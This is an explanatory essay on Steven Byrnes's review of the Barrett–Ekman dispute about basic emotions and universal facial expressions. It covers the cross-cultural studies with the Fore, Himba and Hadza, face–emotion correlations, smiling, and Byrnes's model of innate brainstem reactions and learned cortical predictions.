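# Steven Byrnes on Lisa Feldman Barrett, Paul Ekman and basic emotions

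## What do Ekman and Barrett each claim, and what does each attack?

Psychologists have long argued about whether humans inherit a small set of emotions, each with an expression that people anywhere can recognise, or learn from their culture what a feeling is and what facial expressions mean. Much of the argument has been about faces. Paul Ekman, a psychologist at the University of California, San Francisco, became a leading proponent of inherited emotions. In *Facial Expressions* (1999), he traced the dispute back more than a hundred years and acknowledged that thirty years of research had sharpened it without convincing everyone. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University in Boston, remains unconvinced that emotions are inherited in this way.

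In 2023 Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, reviewed the dispute in an essay, *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*. He had read Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made* and, because she argues so persistently against Ekman, also Ekman's book *Emotions Revealed* and paper *An Argument for Basic Emotions* (Ekman, 1992). He concludes that Barrett is right to reject the view she attributes to Ekman, and that Ekman is right to reject the view he attributes to his opponents. He thinks they disagree with each other much less than they suppose.

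### Ekman's basic emotions

Ekman recalled that he once thought the meanings of facial expressions were socially learned and varied between cultures, but changed his mind when he and others found evidence that some expressions are universal. By calling emotions "basic", he meant that anger, fear and the others are separate states that differ in more than how pleasant or unpleasant they are. He also meant that evolution shaped them because they prepared our ancestors to deal quickly with recurring problems, such as an immediate danger or a serious loss. The paper deals mainly with anger, fear, sadness, enjoyment, disgust and surprise. The Paul Ekman Group's *Universal Emotions* lists the same six and proposes contempt as a seventh.

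Each of these is a family of related states. Ekman and his colleague Wallace Friesen described more than 60 expressions of anger. In all of them the brows come down and together, the upper eyelid rises and a muscle in the lips tightens. They differ in whether the lips press shut or open in a square, and in whether the lower eyelid tenses. Ekman called the common core the theme of the family and the differences its variations. In a later article on his website, he attributed the theme to nature, and the variations more to nurture and the particular occasion. He required the theme to be present in every instance of the emotion, not just in most, and he did not propose that the boundaries between families are fuzzy.

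Ekman listed nine characteristics that mark out a basic emotion:

- a distinctive signal that all humans share
- presence in other primates
- distinctive physiology
- distinctive kinds of triggering event that all humans share
- coherence between the different responses
- quick onset
- brief duration
- automatic appraisal, meaning a fast and often unconscious evaluation of what is happening
- unbidden occurrence: people do not choose to have the emotion

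He used "brief" to mean seconds. When people told him they had felt an emotion for 15 or 20 minutes, and he had a video of them, the video showed the same expression coming and going several times. He thought they had counted several short episodes as one long one.

Ekman thought the evidence was strongest for faces, where it was firm for five emotions and weaker for surprise and contempt. He also reported distinctive patterns in the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands, for anger, fear and disgust. He reasoned that blood goes to the hands in anger to prepare for a fight, and to the large skeletal muscles in fear to prepare for flight. He found no such pattern for enjoyment or surprise, which he explained by saying that neither calls for a particular action. His theory also needed a unique pattern of brain activity for each emotion, but he admitted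 that on this point he was "reaching far beyond the data".

Ekman gave learning a large role in emotion. Losing someone significant may bring sadness in every culture, but who counts as significant differs between them. People also learn to manage their faces, following norms that psychologists call display rules, which govern who may show which feeling to whom. Ekman held that people can strengthen or weaken an expression because others are present, and that the face is easier to control than the voice. This control is imperfect, so an expression that someone is suppressing may still appear briefly, as a microexpression. Byrnes thinks Ekman came to focus on microexpressions because he knew how much voluntary, culturally learned control people have over their other expressions.

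The Duchenne smile, the most important expression in Byrnes's essay, combines two muscles: the zygomaticus major, which makes the lips smile, and the outer part of the orbicularis oculi, which pulls in the skin around the eyes. Researchers usually take it to be involuntary, and Ekman reported that people can tell it from a more social, fabricated smile. But it posed some difficulty for his theory, because amusement, relief, contentment, pride in an achievement and the thrill of excitement all come with this same smile, even though ordinary language distinguishes them. He considered treating them all as one family of enjoyment, but he did not want to simply declare them one to save his theory. Research would first have to find that they share a physiology and a kind of triggering event.

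### Barrett's constructed emotions

In *Why Emotions Are Situated Conceptualizations*, Barrett recalls that as a new assistant professor she was studying how finely people distinguish their own feelings. To check whether those distinctions were accurate, she needed an objective sign of each emotion, so she looked for one in the literature on faces, bodily changes and brain activity.

Barrett, in *Functionalism Cannot Save the Classical View of Emotion*, argues that scientists have searched for over a century without finding any set of facial movements, autonomic changes or neural circuits that consistently goes with one emotion. People in fear tremble, freeze, scream, hide and attack, and some laugh. Barrett and Lida, in *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, make the same point about rodents. A rat that cannot move around freely will freeze. A rat facing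 a certain threat with no escape will kick bedding at it, or jump on it and bite. Rats also use different circuitry to attack a cat than to attack a rival rat. Researchers have called all of this fear, so it is hard to say which circuit would be the fear circuit.

Some findings do support distinct signatures for different emotions. *Using the theory of constructed emotion to inform the study of cognition-emotion interactions*, a paper that builds on Barrett's theory, refers readers to such work by Vytal and Hamann, and Ekman had his autonomic results. Barrett and Lida argue that such findings don't match each other, because the brain "biomarkers" reported for the same emotion vary a great deal between studies. This variation is a real problem for anyone who wants one signature per emotion, but less so for someone who expects only a loose family resemblance.

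Barrett's own proposal is the theory of constructed emotion. *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding of emotion* illustrates it with a person whose brain anticipates meeting a bear, a good example for following the steps Barrett and Lida describe.

Say that a woman is walking uphill in the woods and hears a branch snap. Her brain receives sound and light, and it also senses signals from inside her body, which psychologists call interoception. It has no direct access to what caused any of these. For example, her heart is beating fast, but that could be from the climb.

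To narrow things down, the brain reassembles bits of past experience that resemble the present in some useful way. The resemblance may be abstract. A dog that once chased her and a car that nearly hit her have little in common physically, but both were threats, and both times her goal was to avoid harm. When the brain groups past events like this, on the spot and for a purpose, it is using a concept in Barrett's sense.

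The grouped memories then serve as predictions. They include a plan for the body (a faster heart, muscles ready to run) and the sensations that carrying it out would produce. Preparation for action therefore comes first and the experience arises from it, whereas in the usual account, the walker feels afraid and then gets ready to run.

Next comes a comparison with the incoming signals. Barrett and Simmons (2015) describe this in terms of Bayesian probability, in which

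P(cause | sensations) ∝ P(sensations | cause) × P(cause).

Past experience supplies the last term, the probability of each possible cause before the evidence comes in. The sensations then change that probability. If a deer steps out from the trees, the prediction of a bear fits badly, and the brain can correct it and learn from the error. If a dark shape moves and growls, the prediction holds and gives the racing heart a meaning. That whole event is an instance of fear. With different predictions, such as on a rollercoaster, much the same heartbeat might have been part of excitement.

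Barrett says the purpose of all this is allostasis, the brain's predictive regulation of the body and its energy. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) objects to the weight she puts on the inside of the body. It argues that this emphasis conflicts with the evidence on the James–Lange theory, which held that an emotion is the perception of one's own bodily changes. It also objects that she does not build on rewards and punishers. The comparison with James–Lange is a bit awkward, since Barrett and Lida themselves call that theory ill-considered and hold that bodily signals mean nothing until a concept interprets them. The objection about rewards is harder to dismiss, because they mention reward only as one of the abstract features that a brain computes.

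Children learn emotion concepts from other people. Hearing adults use emotion words encourages them to group together events that look quite different. Barrett and Lida cite experiments in which children learned new ways of categorising facial movements after as little as 12 minutes of experience. On this theory, facial movements have no built-in emotional meaning. A smile can express anger if the person smiling means to intimidate and has learned that smiling can intimidate people.

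In a passage from *How Emotions Are Made* that Byrnes quotes in the discussion below his essay, Barrett sets three requirements for an animal to have emotions. It needs interoception, and must be able to experience what it senses as affect, a general feeling such as pleasantness or agitation. It must be able to learn emotion concepts such as "Fear" and predict with them. And it needs social reality, which means sharing those concepts with others so that the next generation learns them. Byrnes takes her to mean that an animal without emotion concepts has no emotions. Barrett and Lida are a little more guarded, writing that a fly's fear is real for the scientist who watches the fly freeze, "but perhaps not for the fly".

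### The two extreme positions

Byrnes names each extreme position after the person who attacks it, so the "anti-Barrett position" is the one Barrett argues against. In his summary, which he says is a slight caricature, it holds that everyday emotion concepts like "anger" correspond perfectly, one to one, with discrete innate behavioral programs. Barrett calls her target "the classical view of emotion". Byrnes reads her as thinking that almost everyone believes it, including experts and especially Ekman.

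The "anti-Ekman position" holds that facial expressions are entirely social conventions, with no correlation at all between cultures. According to Byrnes, Ekman attributed something like this to the anthropologists Margaret Mead, Gregory Bateson, Edward Hall and Ray Birdwhistell and to the psychologist Charles Osgood. Mead, at least, did oppose Ekman. In *Hard feelings* (2015), an article carried by the website Hot Air, he recalled that her 1975 review of his book *Darwin and Facial Expression* called the book "an example of the appalling state of the human sciences".

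Both sides have also looked for evidence in remote communities. Ekman studied the Fore of Papua New Guinea, Barrett's group studied the Himba of Namibia, and each side claims its findings support its view.

### Are they straw men?

Byrnes thinks Ekman mostly did not hold the anti-Barrett position, though he wishes Ekman had been clearer. Ekman did not treat cold, seething rage and righteous indignation as exactly the same thing. He wrote at length about how culture affects the way people control their facial expressions. He also sold training programs in reading facial expressions, which would make little sense if he thought everyone could already do it perfectly.

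The 1992 paper supports this, in places more strongly than Byrnes does. Ekman saw "no reason to expect that our usual use of language will perfectly represent" the families of emotion, and he did not assign one program to each word. He classed many everyday emotion words as something other than emotions. Irritation is a mood, hatred is an attitude, and jealousy is a "plot" involving three people, in which several emotions may occur. Ekman had earlier used the term "affect program" for an innate program, which Barrett treats as a prime example of believing in a hidden essence that no evidence can dislodge. But by 1992 he was weighing the idea's advantages and disadvantages, and he said that the basic emotions view did not depend on it.

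He did hold a weaker version, however. Barrett commented on the essay that Byrnes was caricaturing her. Byrnes added a correction saying that his statement of the anti-Barrett position is stronger than what she means by the classical view, and that she would also disagree with some weaker claims. He apologised and said that this "doesn't affect anything else in the post".

Even if Ekman never held the caricatured view, Barrett's criticism can still apply to him if it also targets weaker claims. He thought that every instance of anger shares an evolved theme, and that each emotion has its own pattern in the brain. Barrett denies both. She also knows that he allowed for variety. Barrett and Lida cite his 1992 paper on this point, and they say the theories differ in how much variation they predict and how they explain it. Ekman thought that learning and circumstance modify a core, whereas Barrett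 thinks there is no core and that any average face of anger is a fiction, like the average American household of 2.53 people. If anything, Barrett and Lida make Ekman's view sound milder than it was, since they list his paper among views that treat emotions as prototype categories, which they describe as having fuzzy boundaries.

Byrnes is less sure about Barrett. If she rejects the anti-Ekman position, he finds her remarkably uninterested in saying so. In her book she nearly grants that people everywhere smile when they are happy, but then claims that the ancient Greeks and Romans did not do so spontaneously. That claim comes from the classicist Mary Beard, and another classicist, Roland Mayer, has disputed it. Byrnes would bet on Mayer, though he admits that he is in no position to judge.

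On the other hand, Barrett said in an interview that all humans share some behaviors, naming vomiting, freezing, running and fainting. She also suggests in passing that people widen their eyes to improve their peripheral vision when danger may be near. Byrnes wonders whether she would accept a theory that some expressions occur everywhere because they are useful to anyone with a human face. He would also ask her why laughing can't be innate and universal if vomiting can, and why the Duchenne smile can't be if laughing can.

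Her academic papers partly answer this. Barrett and Lida write that the variation in emotion "is not random; it is structured", and that bodies and environments constrain it. That is incompatible with the claim that faces and situations have no correlation across cultures, so she does not hold the anti-Ekman position as Byrnes states it. She denies that a movement has an inherent emotional meaning. She accepts that neurons in the amygdala help to control the circuit for freezing, and objects only to calling them the circuit for fear. She could presumably accept that the muscles and wiring behind the Duchenne smile are innate, but deny that the smile means happiness until somebody's brain gives it that meaning.

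## What do studies of faces in remote cultures show?

Ekman and Barrett can both claim support from fieldwork because they attack views at opposite extremes. The view Ekman attacks implies that situations and facial expressions are uncorrelated across cultures, so, as Byrnes points out, any correlation above zero refutes it. The view Barrett attacks implies a perfect correlation, so anything less refutes it. The actual correlations fall in between.

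He also argues that a test can be ideal for refuting one of these positions but useless for defending the other. Suppose a researcher tells people in an isolated community that Americans have a thing called "anger", gives them 15 stories about it and asks which of two photos shows it. If the stories never mention faces and people still beat chance, expressions aren't arbitrary. But the test can't show that they already had a concept like "anger", because the researcher has just taught them one.

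Now suppose she hands them a stack of photos and asks them only to sort it into piles. If they don't make a pile for each of Ekman's six emotions, those categories are not as obvious to everyone as the anti-Barrett position implies. That wouldn't show that the faces are arbitrary, since people may divide them up differently or ignore expressions. Byrnes likens Ekman's work with the Fore to the photo-choosing test, and the work of Barrett's group with the Himba to the sorting test.

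### The Fore and the story test

Ekman (1993) recalled that the psychologist Silvan Tomkins advised him and another researcher, Carroll Izard, on similar studies at the same time, without telling either about the other. Both found that people in literate cultures, Western and Eastern, largely agreed on which emotion words fitted which faces. Those people might have learned this from films and magazines, but the Fore, who had no writing and lived in the highlands of New Guinea, could not have.

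An early study gave mixed results. Ekman, Sorenson and Friesen asked people to match emotion words to photos of faces, and published their findings in 1969. *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*, a textbook chapter, reprints their figures. Among the Fore who answered in their own language, 82% called the smiling face happy and 54% called the fearful face afraid, but 56% called the sad face angry.

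Ekman and Friesen (1971), in *Constants across cultures in the face and emotion*, used stories instead. They tested 189 adults, who chose from three photos, and 130 children, who chose from two. The anger story said only that someone was angry, or was angry and about to fight. In the sadness story, someone's child or mother had died. The fear story was much longer: a person is alone in a house with no knife, axe or bow, the village is empty, and a wild pig is standing in the doorway and won't leave. The percentages who chose the expected face varied with the other photos on offer:

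| Story | Adults (33% by chance) | Children (50% by chance) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Happiness | 86–100% | 87–100% |
| Anger | 82–87% | 90% |
| Sadness | 69–87% | 76–89% |
| Disgust | 77–89% | 78–95% |
| Surprise | 65–71% | 95–100% |
| Fear | 28–87% | 88–100% |

Most of these are far above chance. For example, 66 adults heard the anger story and chose between an angry, a sad and a surprised face. Guessing would have given about 22 correct answers, and they gave about 54, which is more than eight standard deviations higher if they chose independently. Telling pleasant faces from unpleasant ones can't fully explain this, because 27 out of 31 adults picked the angry face when the alternatives were fear and sadness.

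The results were weakest for fear. Adults usually picked out the fearful face from angry, disgusted or sad ones, but when the alternatives were surprise and sadness, only 28% did, slightly worse than guessing. The textbook chapter says that the children seemed to do better than the adults, and cites this as support for an evolutionary account. But the children chose between two photos rather than three, and none who heard the fear story had to tell fear from surprise.

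Participants may have learned the emotion categories from the test that was meant to find them. Four of the six stories name the feeling, so a listener with no concept of anger could have formed one from the story and then looked for the face of somebody about to fight. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) add that a short list of options stops people from giving any other answer. They cite experiments in which people saw a scowl as fearful after a story about danger, and as determined or puzzled after other stories.

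This is a good reason to doubt that the Fore already divided up emotions as Americans do. It is much weaker support for the idea that expressions are arbitrary, because nobody told the Fore which face belonged to which story. Even if the stories gave them the categories, they must have got the link between each category and its face from somewhere else.

### The Himba and the sorting test

Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014), in *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, wanted to see what people would do without such prompts. The team, which included Barrett, went to two remote villages in northwestern Namibia, where the Himba herd goats and cattle and have little contact with outsiders. They compared results from 54 Himba with those from people tested at the Boston Museum of Science.

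Each participant received 36 photos, in which six people each posed anger, fear, sadness, disgust, happiness and a neutral face. Participants had to sort the photos into as many piles as they needed, so that everyone in a pile was feeling the same emotion. Half of them sorted freely. The other half heard a list of six words in their own language, such as *okutira* for fear, and were reminded of the words while sorting.

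People could make any number of piles, so the researchers counted how often each pair of photos ended up together and used cluster analysis to divide the photos into six groups. Among the Himba who sorted freely, the smiling faces formed one group and the wide-eyed, fearful faces another, but the scowls, pouts and wrinkled noses did not form separate groups. Hearing the six words changed this only slightly. The Americans who sorted freely produced separate groups for smiling, scowling, wide-eyed and neutral faces, but mixed the sad and disgusted faces. Those who heard the words produced all six groups.

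The names people gave their piles differed even more. Americans who sorted freely used an average of 4.45 emotion words each, while the Himba used 0.81. The Himba more often described what the face was doing, such as laughing or looking at something.

These results count heavily against the anti-Barrett position. The Himba dialect has words for all six categories, but people did not sort the faces into them even when they heard those words. The results don't show that expressions are arbitrary, though. Byrnes suggests that people might ignore the expressions, but this applies less here than in the version he imagined, since Gendron and colleagues asked for piles by feeling and repeated the instruction to anyone who seemed to be sorting by person. The better argument is that the Americans tested in Boston didn't produce the six groups on their own either, and nobody would conclude that pouts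 and wrinkled noses mean nothing to Americans.

The Himba also grouped the smiling faces together, and the wide-eyed faces together. Gendron and colleagues suspect that the Himba were responding to how pleasant or agitated a face looked, because happiness was the only pleasant pose in the set and fear was the most agitated. If so, people in Namibia and Boston still agreed about something in those faces, which should not happen if expressions are pure convention.

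The more recent *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* points the same way, reporting little evidence of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of Tanzania, who still get much of their food by hunting and gathering. As Barrett and colleagues describe it, 54 Hadza heard stories and chose between photos, much as the Fore had done, but they beat chance only when the right face and the wrong one differed in pleasantness. This is hard to reconcile with how well the Fore picked out anger, and it suggests that the 1971 figures may be too high, though the correlation is still above zero.

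### How often do people make the expected face?

All of these studies tested what people see in posed photographs. There is almost no evidence on whether people in remote cultures make those faces when they have the feeling. Ekman asked some Fore to show how their faces would look if they were the person in a story, then showed videos of nine of them to 34 American students. Choosing from six words, the students identified happiness 73% of the time, sadness 68%, anger 51% and disgust 46%, but surprise only 27% and fear 18%, about what guessing would give. But posing shows what people think an expression looks like. Barrett and colleagues searched for studies that measured spontaneous facial movements during emotional events in a remote culture, and found none.

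Most of the figures on how closely faces match emotions come from industrialised countries. Barrett and colleagues report a meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols, covering 76 studies and 4,487 people, in which the average correlation between the expected face and a measure of the emotion was 0.31. Squaring that correlation shows that the emotion accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in the face. The expected face appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, and in between 11% and 35% depending on the emotion. When another team filmed children at home, the children scowled in only 16.2% of the situations the researchers classed as anger and raised their voices in 42%.

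The link between emotions and facial expressions is clearly imperfect. Scowling in 22% of angry moments isn't enough to show that a link exists, because people might scowl just as often when calm, and most studies don't report how often a face appears without the emotion. The correlation of 0.31 is better evidence of a link. In babies, even a link that weak can be absent. When a masked stranger approached a group of one-year-olds, 13% made the supposed face of fear and 37% made the supposed face of joy.

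Defenders of basic emotions had already accepted figures of this size. Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, who work in Ekman's tradition, put the correlations between facial movements and reported feelings at 0.25 to 0.40 and called them weak (Keltner, Cordaro and colleagues, 2015, *Debate*). They suggested that people report their feelings inaccurately after the event, and that laboratories rarely produce the kind of situation that causes real fear or anger. They also thought that the face was only part of the signal, along with the voice, posture and touch. Gratitude, for example, has no distinct facial expression, but people can communicate it by touch. The children who shouted more than they scowled fit this idea quite well, though it makes Ekman's theory a good deal harder to test.

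The two camps roughly agree that the correlation is about 0.3 but disagree about what it means. No study that relies on self-reports could find a perfect correlation, even if the anti-Barrett position were true, and neither Ekman nor Barrett defends either extreme. Crivelli and Fridlund, in *Inside-Out*, think the anthropologists Ekman attacked didn't either. In their view, people like Birdwhistell never denied that universals were possible but chose to emphasise variation. Byrnes's argument against the extremes is worth making, but it doesn't explain why the correlation is about 0.3 rather than 0.1 or 0.8.

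A recent review of 21 studies helps explain why cross-cultural studies disagree. In *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues (2026) concluded that spontaneous expressions are largely the same across cultures, while posed ones vary more. For example, athletes at the 2004 Olympics made similar faces when they won or lost, wherever they came from, but those from more collectivist cultures masked their expressions more within the next few seconds. Eight of the studies of spontaneous expressions found some cultural differences, mostly in how often or how strongly people made an expression. None of the 21 studies included an isolated society like the Fore, so shared media could explain some of the similarity among adults.

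Media can't explain similarities in babies' expressions. One study in that review, by Linda Camras and colleagues, compared 11-month-olds from the United States, China and Japan. The researchers held the babies' arms down to make them angry and showed them a growling toy gorilla to frighten them. Gallant and colleagues cite the study as evidence of similarity, since the babies' faces were much the same in all three countries. Barrett and colleagues cite it as evidence against distinct expressions, since the babies made the same faces at the gorilla as when their arms were held. Both are right, because expressions can be common to all humans without there being one for each emotion.

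Studies of online images have found similar results on a much larger scale. According to Barrett and colleagues, Srinivasan and Martinez searched more than seven million images and found 35 facial configurations that recur across cultures. They linked 17 of these to happiness, five to anger and only one to disgust. Gallant and colleagues caution that nobody can tell which of the people in such images were posing.

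### Smiling

Smiling is the best candidate for a universal expression of a particular emotion. The Fore matched smiles to happiness more reliably than they matched any other expression to an emotion, and the Himba grouped smiling faces together. In the passage that Byrnes quotes, Barrett objects that happiness is usually the only pleasant emotion in the test, so people can find the smile by ruling out the unpleasant faces. That is a fair criticism of both studies.

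It doesn't affect Byrnes's other evidence, that blind babies sometimes smile without any coaching in the situations where one would expect it. He treats this as obvious and cites no study. The research on people born blind mostly supports him. Barrett and colleagues describe 13 of the better studies, from 1980 to 2015, which suggest that blind people's spontaneous expressions are much like those of sighted people, although they are less good at posing the standard faces on request. They object that a blind person can still learn about expressions from conversation, books and direct instruction. That objection is reasonable for adults, but a baby can't learn to smile from a description.

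The meaning of a baby's smile is less clear. Newborns raise their cheeks when they are drowsy or asleep, and Barrett and colleagues attribute newborn smiles to brainstem activity that probably reflects arousal, not pleasure. The movement therefore seems innate, but its connection with happiness needs separate evidence.

In adults, smiling is less closely tied to enjoyment than Ekman suggested when he wrote that only one type of smile, the Duchenne smile, goes with actual enjoyment. People can make a Duchenne smile deliberately when they are not happy. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 produced one. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

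Relying on Mary Beard, Barrett says that neither Latin nor Ancient Greek had a word for "smile", and suggests that smiling may have become a universal gesture of happiness only in the last few hundred years. But people do many things they have no word for, so the lack of a word is weak evidence that a behavior was absent. The custom is also unlikely to have spread so recently, because it would have had to reach the Fore before Ekman did, and he chose them because they had so little contact with outsiders.

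Byrnes thought Roland Mayer's rebuttal of Beard looked devastating, but he couldn't find a reply from her and didn't want to side with Mayer just because Mayer had the last word. He said his bet on Mayer was "just based on priors", meaning what he believed about smiling before he looked at the classical evidence. Those priors seem sound given what is known about babies and blind people, though they can't show how to read a Latin text.

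## How does Byrnes combine innate behaviors with learned concepts?

Byrnes's position allows for an imperfect link between facial expressions and emotions. In *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, he divides this position into an Ekman part and a Barrett part.

Byrnes thinks humans have a stock of innate behaviors, such as vomiting, laughing, disgust reactions and Duchenne smiles, which depend on groups of cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He thinks people also learn emotion concepts like "anger" during their lives, as they learn any other concept, and store them in the cortex. In his view, Ekman was trying to describe the behaviors, and Barrett is describing the concepts.

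### The Steering and Learning Subsystems

This position is based on a division of the brain that Byrnes described the year before in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, part of a series he last revised in January 2026.

Byrnes's "Learning Subsystem" makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Byrnes holds that it learns from scratch. Its adjustable settings, probably the strengths of connections between neurons, start out random, so its first outputs are useless and might just make the animal twitch. Training signals then gradually make its outputs helpful.

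The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, doesn't learn from scratch. Byrnes compares it to the part of a tax program that attaches a particular form if a company is in California or Texas. The brain's equivalents would be rules for contracting certain muscles to vomit or getting goosebumps in the cold. Some of these rules work without any learning. Mice, for example, apparently have a bird detector in the brainstem that connects directly to a circuit for running away. The Steering Subsystem also trains the Learning Subsystem, perhaps by rewarding humans for gaining status and squirrels for burying nuts.

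Byrnes argues that evolution can't wire a reaction directly to a learned concept. A mouse's visual cortex may learn to represent an expanding dark shape overhead, but which neurons do this depends on that mouse's experience, so the genome can't specify a connection to them. The mouse therefore needs a second visual system, in the brainstem, whose wiring the genome does specify. The same argument applies to abstract concepts such as debt and popularity, and presumably to "anger" as English speakers understand it. Byrnes writes that nobody expects innate circuits to match English emotion words one to one. He allows in a footnote that some people might, because Barrett spends hundreds of pages arguing against the idea and "must have been responding to somebody".

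He admits his picture resembles the "triune brain", the discredited theory that evolution added a mammalian brain and then a human one on top of a reptilian one. He rejects that history because the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three layers. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* treats his division favourably and relates it to a 2016 proposal that evolution gave the brain many specific measures of error for training different parts of the cortex.

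Byrnes cites some evidence for the division in the discussion below *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 4. The short-term predictor*. In a 1982 study, infant rats whose cortex had been surgically removed still appeared to suckle normally. He calls this suggestive but not definitive, because the cortex is only one part of the Learning Subsystem. He also warns that even a three-month-old baby has had four million waking seconds to learn. The 11-month-olds who made similar faces in three countries had had much longer, which is a good reason for caution about that result.

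### Crying because one expects to cry

Innate reactions and learned predictions affect each other. A golfer who often hears "Fore!" and gets hit in the face half a second later will soon start to flinch at the shout. Byrnes attributes this to a short-term predictor, a circuit in the Learning Subsystem that receives many signals about what is going on (the context) and a training signal for what actually happened. In the simplest version, if a context signal tends to fire about 0.3 seconds before the training signal, its connection to the output gets stronger.

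A hardwired flinch would work from birth, but a short-term predictor can respond to things the golfer's ancestors never encountered, such as the low ceiling of a particular cave. It can also respond to learned concepts, such as the knowledge that she is playing golf, because the genome doesn't have to specify in advance which neurons matter.

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 5. The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, Byrnes adds a switch between two modes. In "defer-to-predictor mode", which applies most of the time, the Steering Subsystem produces whatever reaction the predictor suggests. In "override mode", it ignores the suggestion and imposes its own reaction. In both modes, the resulting reaction also serves as the training signal. In his example, a prediction of food can start the production of digestive enzymes before a meal. An override starts production if someone is eating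 and has too few enzymes, and stops it if no food comes for a long time.

Byrnes mentions crying as another example but doesn't work through it. On his model, it might happen like this. An innate circuit makes a boy cry at his grandmother's funeral. His brain is also representing the coffin, the music and the idea of being at a funeral, so the predictor learns to predict crying in that context. Years later he attends the funeral of a neighbour he barely knew. Nothing there would set off the innate circuit by itself, but the predictor predicts crying, the Steering Subsystem defers to that prediction, and he cries.

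Crying at the second funeral doesn't correct the prediction, either. If p(t) is the predictor's output at time t and r(t) is the reaction that occurs, the predictor learns from the error

r(t + 0.3 seconds) − p(t).

In defer-to-predictor mode, r is set equal to p. As long as the context stays the same, p doesn't change, so the error is zero and there is nothing to learn from.

An override can break the cycle. Byrnes takes an example from David Burns, a psychiatrist who was afraid of heights in high school. His drama teacher had him climb a 12-foot ladder and stay at the top. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, then the fear suddenly vanished, and afterwards he loved climbing ladders. Byrnes thinks a circuit in the brainstem eventually shut the fear reaction off because nothing was happening, and that the resulting error retrained the predictors. He calls this "speculation piled on top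 of speculation", though he thinks it is right. He also argues that the circuit fits the anatomy of the striatum and the research on Pavlovian conditioning, which is better support than a single anecdote.

The context includes whatever a person is thinking, so learned concepts can influence innate reactions. Byrnes imagines someone whose culture has taught them that people get sleepy when a loved one dies, and who then gets sleepy. His model could explain this if the thought of being sleepy has often come just before actual sleepiness.

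One commenter objected that a script doesn't make people cry, and recalled being unable to cry even at their mother's funeral. This is less of a problem for Byrnes than for anyone who thinks culture dictates crying, because in his model the prediction depends on what has accompanied crying in that person's past, and nobody can produce that prediction at will.

### Anatomy and anatomical concepts

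Byrnes explains his frustration with Barrett through a comparison with anatomy. People everywhere have the same body parts, but they don't all divide the body up the same way. One Amazonian language has words for the hand, the stretch of back from the middle of the chest to the upper lumbar region, and the bump on the palm at the base of the thumb. English has a term for that bump too, "thenar eminence", but few people know it.

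How people learn such concepts is interesting, but it isn't anatomy. A textbook chapter on the bones of the hand would be infuriating if every page reminded readers that cultures name the bones differently. Byrnes thinks Barrett does something similar by steering every conversation about facial expressions or bodily arousal towards emotion concepts. She may do this simply because emotion concepts are the subject of her book, but he also considers the possibility that she thinks nothing sensible can be said about expressions without them.

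He grants that the comparison fails in an important way. Learning a word for part of the thumb doesn't change the thumb's shape, but someone's ideas about grief may change whether they cry. Even so, he regards innate behaviors as "a pretty self-contained topic". That seems right for the form of a reaction, such as which muscles move in a sob. It is less convincing for when the reaction occurs, because in his own model learned predictions control reactions most of the time. To explain why people weep at weddings in one culture but not in another, a researcher would have to study what people in each culture have learned.

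### Restating Ekman

Byrnes later added a passage to the essay in which he tries to put Ekman's view in a form that even Barrett might accept. He doesn't claim that Ekman would endorse this version.

Byrnes starts with the Duchenne smile, which he puts in the same category as vomiting. All humans smile this way, and the genome wires the brain so that it happens in some circumstances and not others. People can sense when they are smiling, partly by feeling their facial muscles. With practice, perhaps in front of a mirror, they can get good at noticing it and learn what brings it on, and so understand their own state of mind better. Byrnes doesn't mind whether anyone calls this sense of smiling an emotion.

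They can also learn to notice the smile in others, including people from a remote culture. They learn less from it than they might hope, since the person may just have remembered something pleasant from last week. Byrnes compares it to seeing a stranger vomit. An observer learns something even with no idea why it is happening or how the stranger interprets it. He thinks the same is true of various pouts, scowls and changes in the eyes.

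This version is easier to defend than Ekman's because Byrnes doesn't claim that the smile means happiness, so the fact that judo winners mostly didn't produce a Duchenne smile isn't evidence against it. But it also predicts less, because it doesn't specify when people smile. Byrnes goes further than Ekman in writing as if a suppressed smile always shows up as a microexpression, not just sometimes, but he offers no evidence for this.

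In the comments, Byrnes suggested that replacing "emotion" with "innate behavior" throughout Ekman's work would get 90% of the way to a correct text. When a commenter asked how that could produce Ekman's list of six emotions, Byrnes answered that he wasn't defending the list. Setting the list aside changes more than 10% of Ekman's theory, since the list and the idea that each item is a distinct family are most of what made the theory distinctive.

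### Are expressions universal because they are useful?

Byrnes suggests that the disgust face may be universal simply because it is the best way to get something unpleasant out of the mouth and nose. People could have evolved to make it, or each person could learn it for themselves. He thinks usefulness probably explains many innate and learned behaviors, but that other expressions are at least partly arbitrary signals. For example, angry chimpanzees presumably showed their dangerous fangs by baring their teeth, and angry humans still bare their teeth even though they don't have fangs.

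Barrett suggested that people narrow their eyes to see a possible threat better and widen them to improve peripheral vision. One commenter tried both and found that neither worked. Byrnes replied that a narrower opening keeps more of a scene in focus, as in a pinhole camera. He also held his wiggling fingers above his head and found he could see them slightly higher up with his eyes wide. He gave a 25% probability that the purpose of narrowing the eyes is to improve vision, rather than, say, to protect the eyes or change how the face looks to others. For widening the eyes, he gave 80%. He said he hadn't thought about it very hard.

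Whatever their function, Byrnes had "very high confidence" that both reactions are innate. But people can more easily learn a movement independently if it is useful, so finding it in every culture is weaker evidence that it is innate. Byrnes would need other evidence, such as its appearance in very young babies.

### The objections about feeling and fear

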